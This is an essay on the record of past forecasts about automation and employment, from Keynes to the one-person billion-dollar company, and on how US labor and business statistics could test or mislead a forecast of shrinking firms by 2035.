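In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times as high a century later. He thought so little work would then be necessary that people might share it out in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week". He also warned that people would find ways to save labor faster than they found new uses for it, causing "technological unemployment", but he expected this to be temporary.

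Keynes's deadline is 2030, and his income forecast has already come true in the United States, where output per person is well within the range he predicted. The average American private-sector employee still works about 34 hours a week. Americans have taken some of the gain as time away from work, through longer education and retirement and a shorter week than in 1930, but they have spent most of it on bigger homes, more health care and goods that didn't exist when Keynes wrote.

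Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be able "within twenty years" to do "any work a man can do". When that deadline passed in 1985, personal computers were still new to most offices. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

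Simon's forecast about technology was wrong by decades, but he correctly predicted that there would be no mass unemployment. He relied on comparative advantage, the principle that even if machines are better at everything, it is most efficient to use them where their lead over people is largest and leave the rest to people. This holds only while machines are scarce enough that using one for a task means not using it for another.

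In the much gloomier *The End of Work* (1995), Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer on economics and technology, argued that the world would need fewer and fewer workers to produce its goods and services. He described more than 90 million of America's 124 million jobs as potentially vulnerable to replacement by machines. Rifkin gave no year by which those jobs might go, so his defenders can still call the forecast early, but three decades later the country has 164.2 million people in work, about 39 million more than when the book came out.

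### Why the jobs stayed

Such forecasts leave out that automation can lower costs and lead businesses to expand, as it did in banking. Cash machines took over the task many people thought of as a teller's job. The economist James Bessen found in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that the average city branch in the United States went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004. But branches had become cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of city branches by 43%.

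The arithmetic is simple. If machines take over a share *p* of the work in each unit of output, and customers buy *q* times as much as before, the number of workers an employer needs changes by a factor of

(1 − *p*) × *q*

For the tellers, that is 0.65 × 1.43, or 0.93. City branches needed about 7% fewer tellers in total, whereas a forecaster looking only at the machines would have expected 35% fewer. Later, customers who could bank by phone had less reason to visit a branch, and the number of tellers fell by about a third after 2010.

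A job contains many tasks, and speeding up one of them leaves the others as the bottleneck. Amodei made this point about software at Anthropic's developer conference on 6 May 2026. According to traeai's *A Conversation with Dario and Daniela Amodei*, he cited Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the slow part of a process limits how much you gain by speeding up the rest. Security, code review and design soon hold back an organization that produces three or four times as much code. If writing code takes 40% of an engineer's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the engineer can do at most 1.67 times as much work (1 / 0.6).

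People also find new kinds of work. David Autor and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2022) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. Companies take a long time to reorganize around new machines. The historian Paul David noted in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, nearly two decades after the first power stations, and didn't reach half until about 1920. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned buildings laid out around a single steam engine.

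Some current forecasts repeat the omissions of earlier ones. Daniel Miessler, a security specialist who now runs a company that trains people for an AI economy, argues that the ideal number of employees in any company is zero. He expects job losses to "hit hard" in 2027 and most companies that still have a pre-2023 structure to be at risk of going out of business by 2028. The economist Alex Imas told Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero’*, that the zero-employee claim is "trivially true" of a single company, but that if every company got rid of its employees at once, hardly anybody would have money to buy what the companies made. Imas complained that people in technology think about supply and "nobody talks about demand".

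None of these four mechanisms guarantees that jobs will survive. Amodei, for instance, argues that AI will be good at the new tasks too. An AI agent that can redesign a workflow by itself might also shorten the delay that David described.

### When computers reached the productivity figures

A company that cuts staff without reducing its output raises its productivity, meaning output per hour of work. Large cuts of this kind should therefore raise national productivity figures, as computers were also expected to.

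In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a *New York Times* book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". US productivity outside farming had grown by roughly 1.5% a year since 1973, about half its earlier rate. It grew by about 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, then slowed again to around 1.5% until the pandemic.

The productivity boom of the late 1990s was concentrated in a few industries, even though computers had spread much more widely. A 2001 study by the McKinsey Global Institute, with Solow as an adviser, traced nearly all the acceleration to six industries, including retail, wholesale and semiconductors. Walmart and rivals who copied its methods accounted for much of the retail gain. Someone who concluded in 1987 that computers were useless would have been proved wrong within a decade, as would someone who expected in 1999 that the trend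 would continue.

American payrolls grew by nearly 15 million jobs during the boom between 1995 and 2000, while output per hour also rose quickly. In the years just after 2001, productivity rose even faster, but payrolls stayed below their previous peak for about four years. Fast productivity growth can accompany either result, depending on how much more people buy.

Productivity growth in 2025 was above its long-run average, but only slightly over a full year. The BLS first estimated third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 4.9%, with output up 5.4% and hours worked up only 0.5%, which suggests companies were producing more without hiring. But quarterly figures are volatile, and productivity was up 1.9% from a year earlier, faster than in the 2010s but slower than in the late 1990s.

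The forecast of shrinking companies would require far more. A company that cuts its staff by 75% over nine years without losing output has to raise output per employee by about 17% a year. For an 80% cut, the figure is nearly 20%. For Ismail's firm of 50 to do ten times the work of a firm of 500, output per employee would have to grow about 47% a year between 2024 and 2036. Not every company would have to do this, but firms with at least 500 people employ over half of private-sector workers. Growth of even 17% a year among them would be easy to notice, unless the people they let go ended up in work that produces very little.

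### Frey and Osborne's 47%

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, is the most quoted forecast about AI and jobs, though it estimated risk rather than predicting job losses. It put 47% of US employment at high risk of computerization. Frey, an economist at Oxford, is not the futurist of the same surname who supports Ismail.

He and Osborne, who works on machine learning, asked a group of AI researchers which of 70 occupations computers could take over completely. They trained a statistical model on those answers, using official descriptions of how much each occupation depends on dexterity, creativity and social skill. They then applied the model to 702 occupations and called an occupation "high risk" if its estimated probability of automation was above 70%.

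The paper described these jobs as potentially automatable over "perhaps a decade or two" and included the caveat "we make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", which most news coverage left out. The 47% has done badly as a forecast of lost jobs, because total employment has grown by about 20 million since 2013, but as a claim about what computers could do, it has until about 2033.

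Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn challenged the method in a 2016 paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They used the tasks that individual workers reported doing, instead of assuming that everyone in an occupation does the same work, and found only 9% of jobs at high risk. For example, a bookkeeper who spends half the day on the phone with clients is harder to replace than one whose work matches the official description.

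Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking of occupations has also held up poorly. They thought creative work would be among the last to be automated, and gave accountants a 94% risk but graphic designers 8%, and writers and developers of software applications 4% each. Those last three occupations are now among the ones people worry about most, and Metaculus forecasters expect fewer designers and software developers by 2035.

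### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies most modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten, a period that ended this year.

Part of Hinton's forecast came true within about a year, when researchers built software that beat radiologists at spotting particular conditions on test sets of images, although many such programs did worse on scans from other hospitals. But hospitals kept hiring radiologists. American training programs offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to Deena Mousa's essay in *Works in Progress* that year. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, had over 50% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton told *The New York Times*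 that he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing, but not the direction.

Mousa also cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest talking to doctors and patients, supervising scans and teaching. By the formula above, if software read every scan perfectly and instantly, hospitals would need 64% as many radiologists for the same number of patients. If the number of scans rose by 56%, they would need as many radiologists as before. American rules and insurers also usually require a doctor to sign off on the reading.

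Hinton's forecast is a better test than Simon's or Rifkin's because the software existed and hospitals could buy it. The outcome shows that a machine can be good at an occupation's central task for years without reducing the number of people who work in that occupation.

### IBM and Klarna

In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that AI and automation could replace 30% of the company's roughly 26,000 back-office staff within five years, or about 7,800 jobs by 2028. Two years later he told *The Wall Street Journal* that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources, under 3% of the 7,800, and that IBM's total employment had gone up because it had hired more programmers and salespeople. In early 2026 the company announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States. The five-year period has more than a year left.

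In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Later that year its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, talked of shrinking from 3,800 employees to about 2,000. In May 2025 he admitted that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers again.

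Many reports overstated the case when they treated this as proof that the experiment had failed. Klarna reversed one decision about quality but kept shrinking. Its staff fell from about 5,500 in 2022 to about 2,900 in 2025, mostly because it did not replace people who left. The agents whose work the assistant took over were mostly employed by outside contractors, so replacing them hardly affected Klarna's own headcount. Among well-known companies, Klarna is the closest match to what Diamandis and Ismail describe, though it cut its staff by about half rather than four-fifths, and its founder was preparing to sell shares to the public while he talked about AI.

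### Forecasts about code

Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. A year later, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post that set out to mock the forecast, concluded that it was only slightly wrong. The blogger thought the 90% figure might well be accurate for lines of code and faulted Amodei mainly for oversimplifying.

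Amodei's forecast was right inside Anthropic. Boris Cherny, the head of its coding tool Claude Code, wrote in January 2026 that AI generated all of his own code and "pretty much 100%" of the company's (Fortune, 2026). Amodei's shorter deadline was too early for most other companies.

A month later, Munis (2026), in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*, reported a forecast that the job title of software engineer could be gone by the end of the year. With less than four weeks of the year left, companies still employ people under that title, and even the gloomier forecasters expect many software engineers in 2035. Anthropic itself has kept hiring. The two forecasts concern the same occupation and nearly the same period, so they can be compared directly, which is rare. The forecast of what AI would do was much closer than the forecast of its effect on jobs.

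Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs remains open, since its window runs to 2030.

### The one-person billion-dollar company

The forecast closest to the idea that AI multiplies tiny businesses is the one about a billion-dollar company with a single employee. This would be a "solo unicorn", since investors call a private start-up worth at least $1 billion a unicorn.

Altman started the prediction of a one-person billion-dollar company in an interview with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit. In the version that Armstrong quotes, he expected ten-person companies with billion-dollar valuations "pretty soon". He said that he and other technology chief executives had a betting pool on the first year a one-person company would get there, which would have been "unimaginable without AI" "and now will happen". He gave no date. Fortune (2024) covered the interview that February and took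 him to mean a company that reaches a billion-dollar valuation without hiring anyone, which is the natural reading.

At Anthropic's conference in May 2025, Mike Krieger, then the company's head of product, asked Amodei in what year the first billion-dollar company with one employee would appear, and Amodei answered 2026. Glasp reports that he later told journalists the probability was "more like 70 to 80 percent". He thought the most likely fields were trading with the firm's own money and tools for software developers, which don't require much dealing with human institutions.

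He returned to the subject a year later. daax-dev's *A Conversation with Dario Amodei & Daniela Amodei* (2026) quotes him saying that there had been two-person companies worth $1 billion and one person "worth several hundred million". He didn't name the companies. Seven months remained, which he called "an eternity on the exponential", and Eastern Eye reported that he thought the forecast was "on track".

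The best-known candidate is Medvi, a Los Angeles company that Matthew Gallagher started with AI tools. It finds customers for weight-loss drugs and passes them to outside doctors and pharmacies. PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here* gives its 2025 sales as $401 million, with 250,000 customers and a net profit margin of 16.2%. It was on course for $1.8 billion in sales in 2026. According to Moneywise, Altman wrote in an email to *The New York Times* that he had won his bet.

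He hadn't, on the terms he set, because Gallagher had hired his brother, so Medvi had two employees. The newspaper's article, as quoted in Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam*, conceded that Medvi "is technically not a one-person $1 billion company" because it also has contractors and nobody has put an official value on it. The $1.8 billion is a run rate, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, not the company's value.

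Medvi could still be worth a billion dollars. A margin of 16.2% on $401 million is a profit of about $65 million, and a billion-dollar price would be a little over 15 times that, which isn't unusual for a fast-growing company. A careful buyer would probably pay much less for Medvi. Buntz (2026) pointed out in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* that the US Food and Drug Administration had sent the company a warning before the profile appeared. Medvi also faces a class action over spam and allegations that it used deepfaked images in its advertising.

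Polsia fits the forecast much better on staff size. Its founder, Ben Broca, who also goes by Ben Cera, sells an AI "co-founder" that builds products, answers customers and runs advertising for other people's businesses. Broca told Garfinkle (2026), in *The one-person unicorn*, that he was the only employee and that the company had a run rate of $4.5 million. Two months later, investors put in $30 million at a valuation of $250 million, when the run rate was approaching $10 million, according to Chowdhry, in *Polsia*. That was the highest valuation of any truly solo company that Schneider (2026) could find, in *The Closest Thing Yet to Sam Altman's One-Person Unicorn*, but it is only a quarter of the $1 billion in the forecast.

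Even Polsia relies on other people. Broca uses a law firm instead of an in-house lawyer and another company to run his infrastructure, and calls them a "virtual team". This still fits the terms of Altman's and Amodei's forecasts, because they counted employees. But some of the staff Polsia doesn't employ are on other companies' payrolls, as cleaners were when companies outsourced their cleaning.

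| Candidate | Who works there | Value | Meets the terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medvi | Two employees, plus contractors | No valuation; $401 million of sales in 2025 | No |
| Polsia | The founder alone | $250 million, May 2026 | No, a quarter of the value |
| Base44 | One founder, and a few staff by the time of sale | $80 million, June 2025 | No |
| OpenClaw | One developer and outside volunteers | No company and no price | No |
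| Amodei's unnamed examples | Two people | $1 billion, by his account | No, one person too many |

OpenClaw is an AI agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released as a side project in November 2025. Fanatical Futurist (2026) counts it as proof of Altman's prediction and says that OpenAI acquired it in February. But Altman announced that Steinberger was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would continue as an open-source project under a foundation. Hiring Steinberger at an undisclosed price doesn't make OpenClaw a billion-dollar company. Founder Institute, which runs paid programs for people starting companies, also maintains that a solo unicorn already exists, citing a product "built largely by one person" that sold in a billion-dollar deal. But "largely" implies that other people helped build it.

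As of early December, no one-employee billion-dollar company has appeared, and Amodei's forecast of one expires on 31 December 2026. A funding round before then could still make it correct. Bilanz's *Milliardenfirma mit einem Angestellten* (2026) said in June that such a company could soon emerge. In November, International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) had a more modest headline. If Amodei's forecast fails, that alone wouldn't show he was overconfident, because he gave a 70–80% chance, and such forecasts should fail 20–30% of the time.

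It is also unclear whether AI has much changed the economics of highly valued companies with tiny staffs. *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026) lists companies that reached such valuations with few employees before generative AI. Facebook agreed to pay about $1 billion in 2012 for Instagram, which had 13 employees, and up to $19 billion in 2014 for WhatsApp, which had about 55. WhatsApp was worth up to $345 million per employee, more than Polsia is now.

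Nolan also shows why a solo company tends not to stay solo. Maor Shlomo built Base44, which lets people create software by describing it. He had nobody to watch the servers at night, so he set an alarm every two or three hours to check them himself. He sold to the website company Wix because he knew little about marketing to consumers and needed help to grow. A founder close to a billion dollars has good reason to hire or sell, and can afford to hire almost anyone. J.P. Eggers, who teaches entrepreneurship at New York University, told Nolan that AI bills at lean start-ups can be nearly as high as the salaries the AI replaces.

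A one-person company valued at $1 billion or more would add at most one to the 30.4 million one-person businesses in the US count, so its appearance would be little evidence about ordinary ones.

### How wrong the cautious forecasters were

The BLS's past ten-year projections show how large an error to expect from careful people who do not predict upheaval. The figures are in millions of jobs, and the last three columns refer to the final year of each decade:

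| Decade | Jobs at the start | Projected | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 145.6 | 167.8 | 143.1 | 24.7 too high |
| 2010–2020 | 143.1 | 163.5 | 153.5 | 10.0 too high |
| 2014–2024 | 150.5 | 160.3 | 170.0 | 9.7 too low |

The BLS sometimes revises its data and methods, so these error figures are approximate. The errors come mostly from recessions and from how many people wanted work, not from technology. The BLS assumes full employment in the final year, but the economy was far from it in 2010, after a financial crisis, and in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The country had 162.8 million jobs in 2019, so the second projection was nearly right until a few months before it came due. For the third projection, more people joined the labor force than the BLS had expected.

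Each of these errors is larger than the 5.9 million jobs the BLS now expects the country to add by 2035. Employment 10 million jobs above or below the projection would therefore be quite normal, and wouldn't by itself be evidence that AI had an effect. Only a gap on the scale of Amodei's upper figure would stand out clearly from ordinary errors.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters have also underestimated AI, especially in recent years. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane cited a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that is very hard to program. Google revealed in 2010 that its cars were driving themselves on public roads in California.

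A cleaner test came in 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on a set of difficult competition mathematics problems. At the time, the best model solved about 7% of them. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50%, close to what they had expected three years later.

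AI researchers have made the same mistake about their own field. Katja Grace and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the date was 2060. The AI Futures Project has also moved its dates forward repeatedly this year.

Since about 2012, forecasters have tended to overestimate the effect of machines on jobs and underestimate what machines would be able to do. The older record doesn't fit this pattern. Simon overestimated what machines would be able to do but was right about employment, and the BLS has erred in both directions. The forecasts of job losses came mainly from people who went directly from what a machine could do to who would lose work, without considering the steps in between. Their forecasts would have been too gloomy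 even with perfect knowledge of the technology.

In Grace's survey, experts gave even odds that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116, almost 70 years later than their date for every task. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every occupation, so some of the difference must come from the wording of the question. The word "task" seems to make people think of one part of a job, such as reading a scan, rather than everything a radiologist does.

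The history is more reassuring about how fast AI will cut jobs by 2035 than about how many it will eventually cut. Rifkin's forecast failed because machines never became able to do most of the 90 million jobs, so its failure doesn't show how employers would use machines that could. AI got further in radiology, but the law and insurers kept a doctor in the process. Software engineers have neither protection, and AI now writes the code. Their employers can cut staff as soon as the remaining tasks, such as review and design, also become cheap, and Anthropic is already training its models to do them.

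## How the forecast can be tested, and where the statistics mislead

Neither Diamandis nor Ismail names a data source that could prove him right or wrong. To judge whether a forecast came true, people need to agree on a source, date and threshold, which forecasters call resolution criteria. Handy had none, so he could count part-timers and unemployed people and declare his forecast a success.

### What would have to happen by 2035

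US statistics cover four measures that matter here: employment at large companies, the size of the average company, the number of one-person businesses, and the share of workers who are self-employed. A quantity that has to go from *A* to *B* in nine years must change each year by

(*B* / *A*)^(1/9) − 1

Average company size would have to fall by about 14% a year to drop 75% between 2026 and 2035. The number of businesses would have to grow by about 20% a year to increase fivefold over the same period.

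| Measure | Latest figure | 2035, if Diamandis's ranges apply | Pace needed | 2035, weaker version | Pace needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees at companies that now have 500 or more | 73 million (2022) | 15–18 million | −14% to −16% a year | 55 million | −3% a year |
| Employees per employer firm | 21 (2022) | 4–5 | −14% to −16% a year | 16 | −3% a year |
| One-person businesses | 30.4 million (2023) | 132–165 million | +17% to +20% a year | 50 million | +5% a year |
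| Self-employed share of workers | 10.0% (October 2026) | 40–50% | +17% to +20% a year | 15% | +5% a year |

The figures for one-person businesses assume that the country now has about 33 million of them, the number it would have if growth since 2023 has been average. Diamandis does not forecast the self-employed share, so the table shows what would happen if it rose as fast as the number of companies in his forecast.

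Even the weaker version would be a large change. The number of one-person businesses grew 4.9% in 2021, the fastest recent rate, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. It would have to grow at about that rate for nine years to reach 50 million. A self-employed share of 15% would be well above any in the past three decades.

The stronger version can be tested before 2035. If companies shrank by a steady 14% a year, large employers would lose more than a quarter of their staff by the end of 2028. Ismail expects a hard transition until 2031, so he could reasonably object that the cuts will come later. But if nothing changed before the end of 2031, the forecast would then require companies to shrink by 29% a year and the number of businesses to grow by 50% a year.

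Most of the data will also arrive late. The household survey would give the self-employed share for 2035 within weeks, but on current schedules the count of one-person businesses would appear in about 2037, and figures for employment by firm size at least a year later.

### Employment by firm size

When a firm crosses the 500-employee line, all its employees change size class, so a small layoff can shift many jobs from one class to another. If a company with 510 employees lets 20 go, employment at large firms falls by 510.

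Mergers also move jobs between size classes. If a buyer like e4n acquired 50 local firms with 20 employees each, a thousand jobs would count as large-firm jobs the next year, even if the work and the staff stayed the same. Outsourcing can hide cuts at a large company, because cleaners who move to a large cleaning contractor still count as large-firm employees. The Census figures cover only U.S. jobs, so a company that moves work abroad seems to shrink even if its worldwide headcount is steady.

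The best way to test the forecast is to track the headcount of the companies that have 500 or more employees in 2026, counting merged companies together and including those that later fall below 500. Metaculus's count of Fortune 500 companies with fewer than 5,000 employees doesn't do this, because the Fortune 500 changes every year.

Average firm size is easy to distort. If a million self-employed people incorporated and paid themselves a salary, each would become an employer firm with one employee. The average would fall from 21 employees to about 18 without any company cutting a job.

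Tests of the forecast should also compare employment with output. Small firms account for 45.9% of private-sector employees and 43.5% of the economy, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Releases Frequently Asked Questions About Small Businesses 2026* (2026). If large companies cut staff without losing output, small firms' share of employees should rise much faster than their share of the economy. If both shares rose together, small firms would be taking business from large ones.

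Because firm-size figures are years old when they come out, most people follow the BLS's monthly payroll survey instead. Once a year the BLS corrects the survey using unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly all employers. In September 2025 it estimated that its payroll count for that March was 911,000 jobs too high. That is only 0.6% of all jobs, far too little to confuse with a 75% fall, but it was about half of the job growth the BLS had reported for the year ending that March. Someone could easily mistake an error like this for an early sign that AI is reducing payrolls.

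New companies also enter the survey late, so the BLS estimates their hiring partly from past patterns. If AI lets founders hire fewer employees than before, those estimates will be too high until the next correction.

### Business applications

Business applications are the earliest sign of new businesses, because the Census Bureau publishes each month's total within two weeks. An application is a request for an employer identification number, the tax number that a business needs before it can legally hire anyone. People who work alone often don't need one, but in the Hoover Institution podcast, Davis said they usually have to get one to buy business insurance, borrow in the business's name or set up a limited liability company. The designer could freelance for years without applying, then apply because a new client wants her to be insured. The statistics would then show a new business, although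 hers had existed for years.

The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* leave out requests from estates, trusts, private households and some farms, among others. The remaining applications count as high-propensity, meaning likely to lead to a firm with employees, if they meet at least one of four conditions:

- The applicant is a corporation.
- The applicant says it is hiring.
- The form gives a date for the first wages.
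- The business is in an industry where new firms often hire, such as restaurants or parts of health care, construction and retail.

These rules are sensible on average but misclassify many businesses. Legal services and architecture are on the industry list, so a lawyer who plans to work alone counts as a likely employer. A designer who doesn't incorporate counts as unlikely to hire because design isn't on the list, even if she hires an assistant a year later.

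Researchers such as Palagashvili use the other applications as a stand-in for new one-person businesses. Few of their owners ever hire. Davis, who has studied these businesses with the economist John Haltiwanger, says "a modest share" do but gives no figure. The Census Bureau publishes how many applications become employers within one and two years, but only for all applications combined. Some applicants who never hire also never earn any money, since applying for a number doesn't commit anyone to opening a business.

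The Census Bureau also changes how it classifies business applications. In February 2026 it stopped treating applications from corporations that sell over the internet as high-propensity, after their number jumped and it found that few of these corporations ever hired. Those applications now fall in the group researchers use to track one-person businesses. A comparison that mixes data from before and after the change would show a rise in one-person businesses that came partly from the new definition.

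The figures for new employers have a related weakness. The Census Bureau doesn't yet know how many recent applicants will hire, so it projects the number from what similar applicants did in the past. Suppose 30 of every 100 new restaurants with a given profile used to hire within a year, and AI cuts this to 20. The projection would stay close to 30 until the payroll records arrived, so it would miss the change Diamandis predicts.

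### One-person businesses in the tax records

To count one-person businesses, the Census Bureau starts with the income tax returns of businesses that have no payroll, then removes those that seem to have employees. According to its *Nonemployer Statistics Methodology*, one way it does this is to exclude businesses whose receipts are above a limit that varies by industry. For example, a restaurant with millions in sales and no staff is probably a mistake in the records.

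This rule is reasonable today, but it assumes that one person can sell only so much. If AI agents let a designer run what amounts to an agency by herself, her business could exceed the limit and drop out of the count. The statistics would then leave out the most successful businesses of the kind Diamandis and Ismail describe.

The opposite error happens when a company leases all its staff, meaning that an outside firm acts as their legal employer, mainly to handle payroll and benefits. A company with a dozen leased workers has no payroll of its own, so it can look like a one-person business. The Census Bureau says it has no reliable way to identify such companies.

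The limits on receipts changed in 2009 and 2022, and the Census Bureau advises against treating its annual figures as a continuous series. Even so, the average growth of 2.7% a year comes from the Bureau's own article, which compares 2012 with 2023. The comparison is probably good enough for a rough rate, but some of the 4.7% growth in 2022 may come from the new limits.

Side businesses are the larger problem for the forecast, because a business with $1,000 in receipts counts the same as one that supports a family. The Census Bureau has also published the count by size of receipts since 2009. The number of one-person businesses with, say, more than $50,000 in inflation-adjusted annual receipts would be a much better measure of how many people could be making a living from them, although receipts aren't profit.

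The figures also come out late. The Census Bureau (2025) published the 2023 count in May 2025, and Palagashvili couldn't use the data in her 2026 study because they were about three years behind. The pandemic delayed the 2019 count until June 2022.

Future releases may contain less detail. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June 2026, bars the Census Bureau from using noise infusion in anything it publishes, which means slightly altering each business's figures so that nobody can work out a competitor's. The Economic Innovation Group's *A New Threat to Economic Data*, by a former Census Bureau economist, predicts that the bureau will publish less detail by industry and place as a result. National totals are the least at risk, so a forecast for 2035 should rely on those.

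### Main jobs in the household survey

The Current Population Survey covers about 60,000 households a month. Interviewers ask people with jobs whether they worked the previous week for the government, a company or a nonprofit organization, or were self-employed. They then ask the self-employed, "Is this business incorporated?" The official self-employment rate leaves out those who answer yes, so a test of the forecast has to use the total that includes them, as the 10.0% in the table does.

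The self-employment total includes employers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the United States had 15.0 million self-employed people in 2015. About 3.7 million of them had paid staff, which left around 11.3 million working alone, or 7.6% of everyone in work. Interviewers began asking both incorporated and unincorporated owners about staff only in 2014. The count of people who work alone as their main job is the closest official measure of Diamandis's solo operators.

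The survey still doesn't measure whether self-employed people make a living. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Class of worker* counts people as self-employed even if their business makes no profit or loses money. A laid-off analyst who looked for clients and found none would count as self-employed, not unemployed, if she told the interviewer she had been working in her business. A good test of the forecast would therefore combine the survey with a minimum income.

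About half of the survey's answers come from another member of the household, who may not know the details. The survey also misses a lot of side work. Katz and Krueger asked 2,291 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, whether they had more than one job, using a question close to the official one. Of those who said no, 61% reported other paid work when then asked about gigs and small jobs. Mechanical Turk users are hardly typical, so the share for the whole country is surely much lower, but the standard question clearly doesn't prompt people to mention all their paid work.

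### Why tax records and surveys disagree

American tax records showed self-employment rising after 2000, while the household survey showed it flat or falling. Many people took this as evidence of a gig economy that the survey had missed. In *Reconciling Survey and Administrative Measures of Self-Employment*, Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) matched the same people's survey answers and tax records from 1996 to 2015. They used the survey's annual income questions, which cover side work as well as main jobs. The table shows the yearly averages.

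| | Self-employed in tax records | Not self-employed in tax records |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed in the survey | 5.5 million | 5.8 million |
| Not self-employed in the survey | 11.0 million | 205.8 million |

The tax records had 16.4 million self-employed people and the survey had 11.3 million, but only 5.5 million were in both. Two-thirds of those who reported self-employment income to the tax authorities hadn't mentioned any in the survey, and about half of those who mentioned it in the survey hadn't reported it for tax.

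About 45% of the 11.0 million were employees who didn't tell the survey about a sideline that brought in around $10,000 a year. Another 20% reported having no work, and many of them were students or retired. The other 36% described themselves as employees, but their tax records showed only self-employment earnings, of around $25,000 a year. They may have been contractors who thought of the company they worked for as their employer.

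Abraham and her colleagues don't think either source is more accurate. Tax records contain only what people report, and people paid in cash may report nothing. *Self-Employment Income Reporting on Surveys*, a 2023 Census Bureau working paper, found that self-employed people reported 40% more income to survey interviewers than to the tax authorities.

Tax records can also exaggerate self-employment, because some people gain by reporting it. The US Earned Income Tax Credit tops up the pay of low earners, and for the lowest-paid parents each extra dollar of reported earnings increases the refund. Garin, Jackson and Koustas (2022), in *New Gig Work or Changes in Reporting?*, compared people whose first child was born just before the end of the year with those whose first child was born a few days later. Only a child born by 31 December counts for that year's credit, and both groups had already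 done the year's work by then.

Parents of the December babies were 1.5 percentage points more likely to report self-employment income in the years since 2010. The companies they worked for did not report paying them more, so the difference came from what parents told the tax authorities. The effect was 0.5 points in 2000 and grew as people learned how the credit worked. Garin and his colleagues attribute up to 59% of the growth in self-employment in the tax records to changes in reporting.

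If the number of one-person businesses in tax records rises, part of the increase could come from people reporting income they already had, or from a change in tax law that makes it worth reporting. A rise in both tax records and the household survey would be much better evidence of a real boom.

### The boom that Katz and Krueger took back

Katz and Krueger's survey is the best-known one that seemed to show a rapid move away from ordinary jobs. The BLS had not run its detailed survey of contractors, temps and on-call workers since 2005, so in late 2015 Katz and Krueger ran their own version through the RAND Corporation's online panel. They estimated that 15.8% of workers had such arrangements in their main job, up from 10.7% in 2005. Believers in the gig economy had expected an increase like this.

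The BLS repeated its own survey in 2017 and found 10.1% of workers in alternative arrangements, slightly less than in 2005. Katz and Krueger (2019), in *Understanding Trends in Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States*, compared the BLS result with their own earlier, higher estimate. On a comparable definition, the BLS figure for 2017 was 10.5%, which was 5.3 points below theirs, and they could explain just over four of those points.

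The online panel had too many people with several jobs (13.1% of workers, against 5.2% in the official survey), which accounted for 2.1 points of the gap between the two surveys' results. Everyone on the panel answered for themselves, whereas about half of the official answers came from relatives, who were less likely to describe someone as a contractor. That accounted for another 1.5 points. Unemployment was also higher in 2015 than in 2017, and people take more contract work when jobs are scarce, which explained a further 0.6 points.

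Katz and Krueger concluded that the true increase from 2005 to 2015 was one or two percentage points rather than five. They also reviewed a study of tax records by Collins and colleagues, which found no noticeable rise since 2000 in the share of workers who earn at least $15,000 a year mainly from contracting or self-employment. Most of the growth came from people earning small amounts of extra income.

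Any new survey showing a jump in independent work by 2035 needs the same checks, particularly if it uses an online panel or compares its result with an older figure from another source. A rise in contracting during a recession should also be read cautiously, because it may fade when employers start hiring again.

### How the forecast could look true without being true

Suppose the advertising agency reclassifies 400 of its 600 employees as contractors. They do the same work for the same clients on the same days and invoice the agency each month. AI has replaced nobody, and none of them has started a business in any ordinary sense, but most of the statistics would move the way Diamandis predicts.

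| Series | Effect of the relabelling |
|---|---|
| Agency's headcount | Falls from 600 to 200 |
| Employment at large firms | Falls by 600, because the agency drops below 500 |
| Payroll jobs | Fall by 400 |
| Agency's revenue per employee | Triples |
| Business applications | Rise, if some of the 400 apply for a number |
| One-person businesses | Rise by up to 400, after a delay |
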